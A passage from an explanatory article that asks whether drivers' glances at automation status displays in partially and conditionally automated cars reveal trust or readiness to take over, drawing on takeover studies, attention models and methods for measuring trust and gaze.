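# Driver gaze toward automation status displays as a sign of trust and readiness to take over

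## Driving automation, status displays, trust and takeover

Driving automation steers a car, controls its speed, or does both, over a sustained stretch of driving. While it runs, the driver does less steering and pedal work and, depending on the system, must either watch closely or need not watch at all. A status display in these cars shows what the automation is doing, whether it is available and sometimes what its sensors detect. The display is usually in the instrument cluster, the panel behind the steering wheel that also holds the speedometer. Researchers have recorded drivers' glances at this display and read them as evidence of how far drivers trust the automation and whether they could take back control if something went wrong, neither of which can be observed directly.

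### What the driver must do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself wherever a person could). Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. In Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and stay responsible at all times. In Level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away, but must take over when the car requests it.

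PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the SAE levels, separates Level 2 from Level 3 by who is driving. At Level 2 the human is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals and the system steering, whereas at Level 3 a person in the driver's seat is not. The two levels may feel much the same on a quiet motorway, but a long look at a phone is a lapse at Level 2 and permitted at Level 3.

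UNECE (2024), the United Nations body behind many countries' vehicle regulations, expects drivers who use assistance systems to permanently monitor both the environment and the performance of the vehicle and its systems. A Level 2 driver who looks down at the instrument cluster to check that the car is still steering is therefore doing part of her job, unlike a driver who looks down at a text message, although both take their eyes off the road.

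At Level 3, neither look is a failure of supervision, because the driver does not have to supervise the system. According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's page *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, an early technology of this kind "performs the driving task instead of the driver" on motorway-type roads. The law may still limit what drivers do with the freed time. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, give roadworks and motorway exits as typical places where a Level 3 system cannot continue and the driver must still resume control within a reasonable time.

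A count of glances away from the road is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the level of automation and whether the driver was looking at the status display or at something unrelated to driving.

### What the display shows

In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) built a Level 2 simulator whose basic instrument cluster had fairly typical contents. The cluster showed the car's speed, the driver's chosen speed and following distance, the state of each automated system, the lane markings the car had detected, and an area for text messages. Some production cars also show the vehicles around them, and some put all this on a central screen or project part of it onto the windshield.

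The state of each system matters because one can drop out while the other keeps working. In the simulator, lane centring (automatic steering) dropped out in sharp bends and where the road markings had worn away, while cruise control kept holding the speed. Lane centring came back by itself once conditions improved. Drivers with the basic cluster got no sound or vibration when it dropped out, so a change in the display was their only notice that they were now steering, apart from the movement of the car.

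Some displays also show how close the automation is to failing. Half of the design comparison by Monsaingeon and colleagues used such an indicator, which showed a yellow cloud when a limit was getting nearer and a larger red one when the car was about to reach it, with a message such as "Sharp bend, reduce speed to 85 km/h". Sideways acceleration in a bend equals the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend, so a car with a map can calculate in advance whether the acceleration will exceed what lane centring can handle. Such an indicator gives a driver a much better reason to look at the cluster than a bare "on" symbol does.

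When the driver does not have to supervise the automation, the most important messages are about when it begins and ends. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) equipped a test car with a tone and the instrument cluster message "Autopilot available", a changed cluster view while the automation was active, and a second tone with the words "Autopilot ending". The last message is a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control.

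### One takeover, step by step

A driver may be watching a video as a Level 3 car approaches its motorway exit. The exit is a system limit, a situation that the automation cannot handle and announces with a takeover request. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on what happens after such a request. The timing of the request sets the time budget, which is the number of seconds left before the automation disengages. In that time the driver has to stop watching the video, look up, put their hands on the wheel, decide what the traffic calls for, and steer or brake. In principle these steps happen in order, but in practice they overlap, and the driver does not always look at the road first.

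Pipkorn and colleagues saw this on a public ring road in Gothenburg, with 30 Volvo employees. The participants believed the car was automated, but a second driver was driving it from the back seat with hidden controls. Participants could read or use their phones, and had six seconds to respond to each takeover request by pressing two buttons on the steering wheel. The team likens the system to Level 4, but participants had the duties of a Level 3 driver, with nothing to do while the system ran and a takeover on request. The share of gaze on the road fell from 37% at the moment of the request to 8% one second later, as people who had been watching the road looked down at the instrument cluster to find out what the tone meant. After three in four requests, they looked at the cluster at least twice within the six seconds. They took about 15 seconds to return to watching the road as much as they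 did in manual driving.

The design surely explains part of this. The cluster gave drivers plenty to look at, with a red bar that shrank as the time ran out and two more bars that closed in on each other while the driver pressed the buttons. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest projecting the message onto the windshield instead, but warn that a driver might then face the road while still reading it.

Drivers tend to be physically ready to take over before they understand the situation. Liang and colleagues cite findings that drivers take about the same time to become physically ready in different scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first conscious control input, which researchers generally define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. In one analysis they cite, of 520 takeover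 cases, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. The distributions have a long tail of slow drivers, for whom a time budget based on the average is too short. But outcomes also worsen when the budget is so long that the request comes unnecessarily early.

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is much shorter than the 15 seconds drivers' gaze took to settle on the road in Gothenburg. The figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many drivers are in control of the car well before their eyes have settled on the road. Pipkorn and colleagues also conclude that takeover times may overstate drivers' ability to drive safely after automation.

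A takeover can also begin without a request. In a silent failure, the automation stops responding correctly but gives no warning and still shows as active. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, give the example of a car that misses one edge of its lane and starts to follow another road marking. They imitated this in a simulator by adding a constant steering error in a bend, and asked drivers to take over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel when they saw the need. Drivers took longer to react to milder errors. The team predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures of this sort, based on the spread of responses.

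Here the driver must be watching the road to notice the error. The instrument cluster still shows lane centring as active, and looking at it takes up time. In principle, a display that draws the detected lane could reveal the error if the driver compared the drawing with the real road. Mole and colleagues add that a failure signalled only by a visual alert is in effect silent for a driver who is not looking at the alert, which is relevant to every status display.

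### Trust, reliance and readiness

Trust is the driver's attitude that the automation will do its job when the outcome is uncertain. A commuter who believes that her car will keep its distance from the lorry ahead trusts it to do so, even if she never switches the system on. Walker and colleagues stress that nobody can observe this attitude directly. Observers can see reliance, which is what the driver leaves to the automation. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload and time pressure. A nurse driving home after a night shift may hand the steering to a system he thinks mediocre because he is tired.

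Trust calibration is how closely a driver's trust matches what the automation can do. A driver has well-calibrated trust if they expect lane centring to work on a motorway with fresh lane markings but to fail among the doubled lines of roadworks. Most people have to learn this, and they can stop learning early. Walker and colleagues describe a road study in which 15 drivers read the manual for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car in front, and then used it for the first time. They drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and had levelled off by the fifth. However, drivers tend to forget limitations that they have read about but never met on the road. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the kinds of situation drivers have met, rather than by hours or kilometres.

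They also observe that a secondary, non-driving task such as watching a video can interfere with trust calibration, since a driver absorbed in it does not see how the car behaves. The main attraction of conditional automation is the freedom to look away, but this freedom removes much of the evidence from which a driver could learn how far to trust the system. At Level 2, trusting the system beyond its abilities is the greater danger, because the driver is the only safeguard.

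Takeover readiness is a driver's ability at a given moment to resume control safely and in time. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026), a paper about cars that can reason and converse with their drivers, sharply distinguishes it from both trust and reliance. The paper offers a synthesis and no new experiment, but the distinction hardly needs experimental support. A driver who willingly hands over control may be unable to take it back if his seat is tilted back and he has a laptop on his knees, while one who distrusts the automation may be ready to step in because she keeps her eyes up and her hands near the wheel. Distrust can also reduce readiness, as when a driver checks the cluster so often for signs of trouble that he misses the brake lights ahead.

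Readiness to take over involves looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car. These develop at different rates, and a glance at the road is direct evidence only of the first. In Feng's example, a car nearing roadworks prompts its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The driver may have understood the scene, or may only have followed the prompt.

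### What a glance is

Studies of drivers' gaze use a few common terms, which are defined in an international standard, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020). An area of interest is a region the researcher defines in advance, such as the windshield or the instrument cluster. A fixation is a short pause of the eye on one point, typically for 0.1 to 2 seconds. A glance is an unbroken period of looking within one area of interest, and may include several fixations. Not all studies keep to these terms. In *Eye tracking use in researching driver distraction*, Cvahte Ojstersek and Topolsek (2019) reviewed 139 publications and found that some counted glances and others counted fixations, so totals for the same display may not be comparable.

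Interpreting the count is harder. Eye trackers record only the direction of gaze, as Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) argue in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*. They do not record why a driver glanced somewhere or what the driver took in. People sometimes look straight at something without noticing it, and they also pick up a good deal through peripheral vision.

Glances at the instrument cluster are especially hard to interpret because the cluster shows both the automation status and the speed. When the participants in Gothenburg drove manually, with no automation to check, they already looked at the cluster more often than anywhere except the road. Some of the glances in any study of automated driving must be of this ordinary kind. Others may come from a driver who doubts the system, is preparing to take over, or has just heard a tone and wants to know what it means. It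 is therefore unclear whether looking at the status display reveals distrust, readiness, both or neither.

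## What a glance at the status display could mean

### From the process plant to the car

The idea that checking reveals distrust predates automated cars. It comes from research on supervisory control, in which a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that otherwise runs automatically, as in a chemical plant or an airliner. According to Bainbridge (1983), automation leaves this person to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it is not, to call a more experienced operator or take over. A driver using partial automation has the same work but cannot call someone more experienced.

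*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments on how operators' trust relates to their use of automation in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Lee (2020) later rebuilt the simulation for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. In this version, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater at 70 to 85°C counts as pasteurised, while cooler milk goes round again and hotter milk goes to waste. The operator controls the heating by hand and can either set the pump's flow rate or leave it to an automatic controller. In some sessions the pump ran 10% faster than requested or at randomly wrong rates, and in some the display of the pump's rate had the same kinds of error.

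Muir and Moray's operators used an automated pump when they trusted it and otherwise preferred manual control. They also monitored it more when they trusted it less, since an operator who thinks the pump may malfunction has a reason to watch it. Gaze researchers make the reverse inference, from frequent looks to low trust, and Hergeth's simulator study later applied it to automated driving.

Inferring distrust from a glance at the display works only if distrust is the main reason people look, and if it draws their eyes to the display. Both assumptions are safer in a plant than in a car. A plant operator has to judge the pump from readings on a screen, but a driver who doubts the lane centring can watch the lane, so distrust might well lead to more looks at the road and fewer at the status display. A driver who doubts the display itself has even less reason to consult it. Display errors can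 also reduce trust in the machine. In Lee's first repeat of the experiment, random display errors lowered average trust in the pump from about 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale.

The original evidence is also thin. Lee reports that the original sample was six male engineering students, who left the pump on automatic only about 12% of the time. They mostly ran the pump themselves, unlike a driver who is using the automation. In Lee's first repeat, 12 male students used the automatic pump about 64% of the time, and trust correlated only moderately with use (0.31). In a second repeat, with 12 engineering students, the correlation was 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first repeat measured trust, performance and use of the controls but not monitoring, so it does not test the finding that gaze research adopted.

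### How much checking is enough

Moray himself later objected to a closely related inference. Researchers had seen operators miss failures in highly reliable automation and concluded that they were complacent, meaning that they trusted the system too much to monitor it properly. Moray and Inagaki replied in 2000 that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). They argued that nobody can call monitoring too little or too much without first working out the optimal rate. Even an operator who checks at that rate will miss some failures, because a failure can begin and end between checks.

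The optimal rate of looking at a display depends partly on how fast the display changes. To follow a fluctuating reading, an observer must look at it more than twice in each cycle of its fastest fluctuation. A reading that rises and falls every ten seconds therefore needs a look at least every five seconds or so. When a status symbol changes only once an hour, there is almost nothing to follow, and the optimal rate depends mainly on how long a change can safely go unnoticed.

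A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose a driver checks the status display every *T* seconds. Each check has a cost *c*, because the driver is not watching the road. Lane centring drops out on average λ times per second, and every second in which the driver has not noticed costs *k*. On average a drop-out falls halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for *T*/2 seconds. The average cost per second is then

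*C*(*T*) = *c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2

and it is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*k*).

With invented values of 1 for *c*, 3 for *k*, and one drop-out every ten minutes, the best interval between checks is 20 seconds. If drop-outs become four times rarer, the best interval doubles to 40 seconds. A driver who then checks half as often is not complacent, because she has adjusted correctly to a more reliable system.

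The formula also shows why checking is a poor gauge of trust. Trust affects the interval through the driver's estimate of λ, the rate of failure, but the other two quantities matter just as much. A father with two children in the back may check more often because a missed drop-out would do more harm, and a driver on an empty road may do so because looking down is less dangerous. Both may trust the car as much as a driver who hardly checks at all. An observer can't work out the driver's estimate of λ from the interval without knowing the other two quantities.

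The model is crude because it assumes that every look reveals the true state of the automation and that only drop-outs matter. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a fuller model for a flight simulation in which people had several tasks and automation handled one of them. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, contrary to the simple formula, so the benchmark depends heavily on the task and on which costs the modeller includes. The fuller model also changed the reading of some earlier data. People with constantly reliable automation had monitored it inefficiently, which looked like complacency, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

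### The SEEV model

Optimal sampling concerns how people should look. SEEV, a model of visual attention named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, predicts where they will look. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots at work. For each area of interest (AOI), the model calculates

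*P*(AOI) = *s*·*S* − *ef*·*EF* + *ex*·*EX* + *v*·*V*

where *P* stands for the probability that a person attends to the area. The capital letters on the right describe the display or the surroundings, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each property steers attention. Since nothing in the sum keeps it between 0 and 1, it is easiest to think of the result as a score, with higher-scoring areas attracting more looks.

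Salience (*S*) is how strongly an event catches the eye. Gore and colleagues score events rather than displays, from 1 for a change without any brightening to 4 for flashing. A steady green steering-wheel symbol has no salience in this sense. When lane centring drops out, the change scores 1 if the symbol only turns grey and 4 if it flashes.

Effort (*EF*) is the only term that reduces the score. The software calculates it by dividing the angle between where the driver is looking and the area in question by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. For a driver looking at the road, an instrument cluster 20 degrees below his line of sight would have an effort of 0.22, and a central screen 45 degrees away would have an effort of 0.5. Projecting the status onto the windshield brings the effort close to zero. The angle to the cluster would be different for a driver looking at a phone in his lap.

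Expectancy (*EX*) is how often a person can expect something new in an area, and modellers estimate it from the rate of events there. Gore and colleagues give the example of an altimeter during a controlled descent, where the reading changes continuously but at a constant rate, so the pilot can predict it and expectancy is zero. A plain "on" symbol during an hour of quiet motorway driving is just as predictable. A display of the surrounding traffic changes constantly, so SEEV predicts more looks at it, whatever the driver thinks of the automation.

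Value (*V*) is how much the information matters to what the person is doing. The modeller calculates it by multiplying each task's importance by the area's relevance to that task and adding up the products. In one of Gore and colleagues' examples, avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and keeping speed and heading has 0.2. This gives the front window a value of 0.5 and the nearby flight display only 0.08. In a Level 2 car, the status display gets its value from showing whether the driver has to steer. At Level 3, it gets more of its value from any sign that a takeover is near, and the road competes with it less for the driver's attention.

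The model predicts pilots' gaze well. Wickens and Sebok report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and the way pilots distributed their attention in a realistic simulation of an automated Boeing 747 cockpit. An extended version predicted, with correlations above 0.95, how quickly and accurately pilots noticed changes in flight mode annunciators, the small indicators that show what the autopilot is doing. These are the closest thing in a cockpit to a car's status display. However, the correlations above 0.95 compare conditions rather than people, so they don't explain why one pilot checks more than another.

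Trust is not one of the four terms. It could enter through expectancy, because a distrustful driver expects more failures, but modellers usually set expectancy from the actual rate of events, not from what a particular driver believes. Even if they used beliefs, a driver who expects a failure and one who expects a routine takeover request could have the same score. Much of the variation in looks at a status display may be unrelated to trust.

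### Six reasons for the same glance

A driver may look at the status display out of distrust, but there are at least five other possible explanations. The driver may be unsure which mode is active, expect a takeover request, or still be learning what the symbols mean. Something on the display may have changed conspicuously, or the driver may be bored and find the moving picture of the traffic mildly interesting. Any of these can produce a glance of the same length at the same place, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the timing of glances and what happens when circumstances change. The predictions in the table follow from the theory and are not experimental results.

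| Cause of the glance | Pattern over time | Observation that would separate it from distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Frequent at first, falling as the car proves itself, rising again after an error | For comparison: looks rise and fall with the trust the driver reports, even when the display and the route stay the same |
| Doubt about the mode | Bunched around button presses, drop-outs and reactivations | A clearer mode symbol reduces the looks although the car drives no better |
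| Expecting a takeover request | Rising towards a motorway exit or another known limit, then stopping | Looks follow the route, and drivers who report high trust show the same rise |
| Learning the interface | High in the first minutes, then a steady decline | Looks return when a designer rearranges the symbols, but not when the car makes an error |
| A salient change | Within a second or two of the change | Looks vanish when the designer removes the flash or animation |
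| Idle interest | Irregular, and most common on quiet stretches | A film or a conversation takes the place of the looks, while the driver's reported trust stays the same |

Learning is probably the hardest of these to tell from distrust, because both predict fewer looks at the display over the first few drives. In the road study of adaptive cruise control that Walker and colleagues describe, trust rose steeply after the first drive, which is also when a new user is getting to know the display. If a study finds that trust rises while looks at the display decline, the two changes may be unrelated. An experimenter can separate learning from distrust by changing only one thing. New symbols on an unchanged car should bring back the looks that come from learning, while a steering error with familiar symbols should bring back those that come from distrust. The steering error is still an imperfect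 test, because a driver who feels the car lurch may look down just to check whether the system is on. Experiments that expose drivers to system limits have the same problem.

A driver who fully trusts the car may still look at the display because they expect a takeover request. If they are sure that the car will hand over control at the exit, they have good reason to watch for the message. Drivers may also look out of idle interest. Someone who trusts the car enough to stop watching the road has time to look at the animated display, so more looks could go with more trust, the reverse of the usual relation.

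The causes also combine. Within one minute, a new user on a road with worn lane markings may be learning the symbols, unsure of the mode and distrustful of the automation, and she may not be able to say afterwards which of these made her look.

### What one frequent checker reveals

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given an observed effect, can illustrate the difficulty through an example with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 people drive the same automated car, and an observer labels drivers "frequent checkers" if they look at the status display more than a set number of times per minute. To keep the arithmetic simple, each driver belongs to only one group.

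| Group (invented numbers) | Drivers | Share who check frequently | Frequent checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust the automation | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Trust it, but are unsure of the mode | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Trust it, and expect a takeover request | 150 | 60% | 90 |
| Trust it, and are learning the display | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Trust it, with no special reason to look | 250 | 4% | 10 |
| All drivers | 1,000 | 40% | 400 |

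Before seeing any gaze data, the observer should put the chance that a given driver distrusts the car at 20%. The driver then turns out to be a frequent checker. Bayes' rule gives

*P*(distrust | frequent checking) = (0.60 × 0.20) / 0.40 = 0.30.

The chance that the driver distrusts the car has risen from 20% to 30%, so the driver still probably trusts it, even though distrustful drivers are assumed to be much more likely than not to check frequently. If the rival causes did not exist and all 800 trusting drivers had the last group's 4% rate, only 32 of them would check frequently, and the chance that a frequent checker distrusts the car would be 120 in 152, or 79%. The inference from checking to distrust depends almost entirely on assuming that trusting drivers have little reason to look.

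Better timing helps only to a limited extent. If the observer waits until the drivers know the display, so that only 10 of the 80 learners still check frequently, the chance of distrust rises to 36%. If the observer also leaves out the minutes before motorway exits, and this cuts the number of drivers who expect a request from 90 to 9, the chance rises to 48%, which is still only about even. This assumes that the distrustful drivers go on checking as before.

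Checking and distrust are still related across the whole group. Thirty percent of the frequent checkers distrust the car, compared with 13% of the other drivers (80 of 600). The correlation is about 0.2, which a study of all 1,000 drivers would easily detect. But a car that treated every frequent checker as distrustful would be wrong about 70% of them. Evidence that gaze and trust are related across a group therefore does not justify judging an individual driver's trust by their gaze.

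### Help or harm to readiness

Whatever prompts it, a glance at the status display helps a driver prepare to take over when the driver needs to know who is steering. In Monsaingeon and colleagues' simulator, lane centring could drop out in a bend without a sound, and a driver who had just checked the cluster would know to steer. Peripheral vision is a poor substitute for such a check. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) tested an extended SEEV model against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events. They link many aircraft accidents partly to crews who failed to notice an inconspicuous event away from the centre of their vision. A driver watching the road could likewise miss a symbol that quietly turns grey.

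The same look also takes the driver's eyes off the road. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres every second, so it travels 61 metres during a two-second look at the cluster. If the lorry ahead brakes in that time, knowing the mode does little to help the driver. In a silent failure the look is worse than useless, because it draws the driver's eyes from the lane and gives false reassurance.

The meaning of a glance depends largely on what the driver would otherwise be looking at. At Level 2 that should be the road, so every look at the instrument cluster takes attention away from it, and the driver should look only often enough to keep track of the mode. At Level 3 the driver may be watching a film. Looking from the film to the status display takes no attention from the road, and may give the driver a useful warning that the exit is two minutes away. But the driver still has to look up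 to see the traffic in the next lane, because the display does not show it.

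## How trust, its calibration and gaze are measured

To test whether drivers who trust their car look at the status display less, researchers need to measure both trust and gaze. They can measure each in several ways, so two studies that seem to disagree may have measured different kinds of trust or counted different kinds of glances.

### Three kinds of trust

Following earlier models, Walker and colleagues distinguish dispositional, situational and learned trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before they encounter a system and varies with personality, age and culture. Situational trust is trust in one situation at one moment, such as when a driver's car is overtaking a lorry in heavy rain. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system. People form some of it before their first drive, from the manual, the news and their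 friends (initial learned trust), and the rest as they use the system (dynamic learned trust).

Walker and colleagues complain that researchers mix up situational and learned trust. A driver who gives a low trust rating in the rain may be reacting to the rain, or to something the car did last week. The timing of the question helps to separate the two kinds of trust. Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, gave 30 young men a trust questionnaire before they used a simulated automated car, so the scores can only reflect expectations.

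Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, asked 45 people about their trust before and after each of five simulated city drives. Average trust tended to rise during a drive and fall over the day or two before the next one. In the first of their two experiments, pre-drive scores rose significantly over the series but post-drive scores did not, partly because the last drive ended with a failure, which lowered the final score. Even so, if they had asked only after each drive, they would have found no significant growth in trust.

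### Questionnaires and single ratings

The most cited questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998). It has 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust. To get a single score, researchers turn each of those five ratings *r* into 8 − *r* and average all 12. This treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so a driver who finds the car reliable but is also somewhat suspicious of it scores near the middle, as does a driver with no opinion.

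It is unclear whether distrust is simply the opposite of trust. McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, looked at which answers rise and fall together and found two groups of statements rather than one. Walker and colleagues suspect that such results mostly reflect how people respond to negative wording. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of 30 measures, cite research in which distrust looks like a separate attitude. This matters for gaze research because drivers' checking could follow distrust more closely than a lack of trust, and a single average score would hide this.

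The scale has other weaknesses. Jian's team tested single words but did not report how they turned them into statements, according to *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert assessment in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues examined whether the questionnaire itself biases people towards favourable answers, and Kohn and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that it does.

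McGrath and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion. In their first study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Average trust differed by 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations between the good and bad versions, a very large effect, and the scores strongly predicted whether people said they would use the system. But the participants only read about the systems, and the same survey measured both their trust and their intentions. The study therefore can't show that the scores predict what someone does in a moving car.

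Körber's 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire has 19 statements in six groups, covering the system's reliability, how well the driver understands it, familiarity with similar systems, the developers' intentions, the driver's general tendency to trust automation, and trust in the system itself. The groups let researchers see which belief has changed. Many researchers use only some of the groups, and Nkusi and colleagues averaged three (trust, reliability and understanding) into one score.

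Averaging all the questionnaire's statements into one trust score can mislead in a study of gaze. *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (HRI Scale Database, 2025) includes the statement "The system state was always clear to me." A driver who often checks the instrument cluster probably knows the state better, agrees more strongly, and so gets a higher "trust" score. More looking would then go with higher scores even if the drivers all trusted the car equally. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting each group of statements separately.

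Neither questionnaire is practical in the middle of a drive, so drivers usually answer at the end, from memory. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, instead asked 40 drivers over an intercom, eight times in each 15-minute drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?" The question came 10 and 90 seconds after events such as a swerve, and drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust fell when the car strayed into the next lane, then recovered within the same drive. If the failure came early, a questionnaire at the end would have measured only the recovered level.

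However, a single rating doesn't show why a driver chose it. A driver who answers "3" may doubt the steering, the weather or their own ability to step in. Walker and colleagues would use single items only when there is no alternative, but Ebinger and colleagues defend them for studies that follow trust from moment to moment. Kohn and colleagues cite mental workload research in which one question did as well as a six-item questionnaire, and repeated use of the questionnaire raised workload by 18%. They add that nobody has compared short and long trust measures as thoroughly. McGrath and colleagues offer a compromise, a three-statement version of the Jian scale, which also detected differences in how trustworthy a system was.

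Repeated questions can also interfere with gaze measurement. A spoken question about the system may well prompt the driver to look at the status display, so it seems wise to exclude the seconds after each question from the gaze data.

### One minute of gaze

The invented record below illustrates the usual gaze measures. It covers 60 seconds in a Level 2 car with the automation active throughout. At 33 seconds, a message about faint lane markings appears in the instrument cluster.

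| Glance | Area of interest | From–to (s) | Duration (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Road | 0–10 | 10 |
| 2 | Cluster | 10–11 | 1 |
| 3 | Road | 11–20 | 9 |
| 4 | Phone | 20–23 | 3 |
| 5 | Cluster | 23–25 | 2 |
| 6 | Road | 25–36 | 11 |
| 7 | Cluster | 36–37.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | Road | 37.5–46 | 8.5 |
| 9 | Phone | 46–49 | 3 |
| 10 | Road | 49–54 | 5 |
| 11 | Cluster | 54–55.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | Road | 55.5–60 | 4.5 |

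Under ISO 15007, the international standard for measuring drivers' gaze, a glance starts when the eyes begin to move towards an area and ends when they begin to move away. Its duration therefore includes the eye movement towards the area, and there are no gaps between consecutive glances.

In the formulas below, *T* is the total time the automation is active, *t* is the time the driver spends looking at an area, and *n* is the number of glances at it.

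| Measure | Formula | Value in this record |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-off-road percentage | 100 × (*T* − *t*road) / *T* | 100 × 12/60 = 20% |
| Cluster share | 100 × *t*cluster / *T* | 100 × 6/60 = 10% |
| Monitoring frequency (cluster only) | *n*cluster / *T* | 4 per minute |
| Mean single-glance duration (cluster) | *t*cluster / *n*cluster | 6/4 = 1.5 s |
| Time to first fixation (cluster) | start of first fixation after the event − time of the event | 36.1 − 33 = 3.1 s |

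The eyes-off-road percentage does not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the instrument cluster. Nkusi and colleagues counted the windshield as the road and everything else as looking away. Their drivers had their eyes off the road about 20% of the time whether or not the car had announced system limits during the drive. Only the separate measure of gaze on the cluster showed a difference between the groups, with a clearly higher share in the group that encountered such limits.

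Studies also calculate the cluster share in different ways. Tang and colleagues divide fixation time on the instruments by total fixation time, which leaves out blinks and eye movements. If the invented driver's fixations total 54 seconds, with 5 seconds on the cluster, the share is 9.3% rather than 10%. Tang and colleagues also count pauses of at least 80 milliseconds as fixations, while Nkusi and colleagues require at least 100. These differences are small, but together they make studies harder to compare.

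Monitoring frequency depends far more on definitions, and the same minute of the record can give three different figures. If only glances at the cluster count as monitoring, there are four. If glances at the road also count, as they may in a Level 3 study where the driver is free to watch a film, there are ten. A researcher who counts each unbroken spell of monitoring once, even if the driver's eyes move between the road and the cluster during it, gets three.

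Ebinger and colleagues use a simpler ratio, which divides looking time between the driving task and a video. With the phone in place of the video, the invented driver spends 90% of the minute on the driving task. A driver who watched the road for 54 seconds and never glanced at the cluster would get the same result. The ratio suits a study of how much drivers supervise the car, but it can't show how they use the status display.

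A similar choice affects glance duration. The longest single glance away from the road in the record lasts 3 seconds. But at 20 seconds the driver looks at the phone and then straight at the cluster, so their eyes are off the road for 5 seconds without a break. The longer figure matters more for safety. Averages hide such cases, so Nkusi and colleagues plotted the whole distribution of times off the road. Over repeated drives in the car without system limits, the distribution shifted towards longer looks away, although the total share of time off the road hardly changed. They did not test this shift statistically.

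Time to first fixation can overstate how quickly drivers notice a message, because a driver who happens to look down at the right moment also gets a short time. Someone who checks the instrument cluster four times a minute at random has a 19% chance of looking at it within any given 3.1 seconds. Researchers therefore need many events, or a comparison with moments when no message appears. They also have to decide how to treat drivers who never look, because dropping them from the average makes the message seem more noticeable than it is.

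None of these measures captures the order of glances. For that, researchers use a matrix of transition probabilities. The probability of moving from area *i* to area *j* is

*p*(*i*→*j*) = *n*(*i*→*j*) / *n*(*i*)

where *n*(*i*→*j*) is the number of moves from *i* to *j* and *n*(*i*) is the number of all moves out of *i*. The record contains 11 moves.

| From | To road | To cluster | To phone |
|---|---|---|---|
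| Road (5 moves) | – | 3/5 = 0.6 | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| Cluster (4 moves) | 4/4 = 1.0 | – | 0 |
| Phone (2 moves) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 | – |

The bottom row, which shows where the driver looks after the phone, is the most interesting. A driver who looks from the phone to the cluster may be checking that the car is still steering before looking up, while one who looks straight at the road is checking the traffic first. Two drivers with the same cluster share can differ completely in where they look after the phone. However, the row is based on only two moves, and one more would change it a good deal, so a usable matrix needs a much longer recording. The matrix also ignores how long each glance lasts and everything that happened before the latest one.

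### Telling the cluster from the windshield

An eye tracker estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and software assigns that direction to an area of interest. The instrument cluster sits just below the windshield, so a small vertical error can make the software record a look at the road as a look at the cluster. If the cluster is 75 cm from the driver's eyes, an error of one degree shifts the estimated gaze point by about 1.3 cm.

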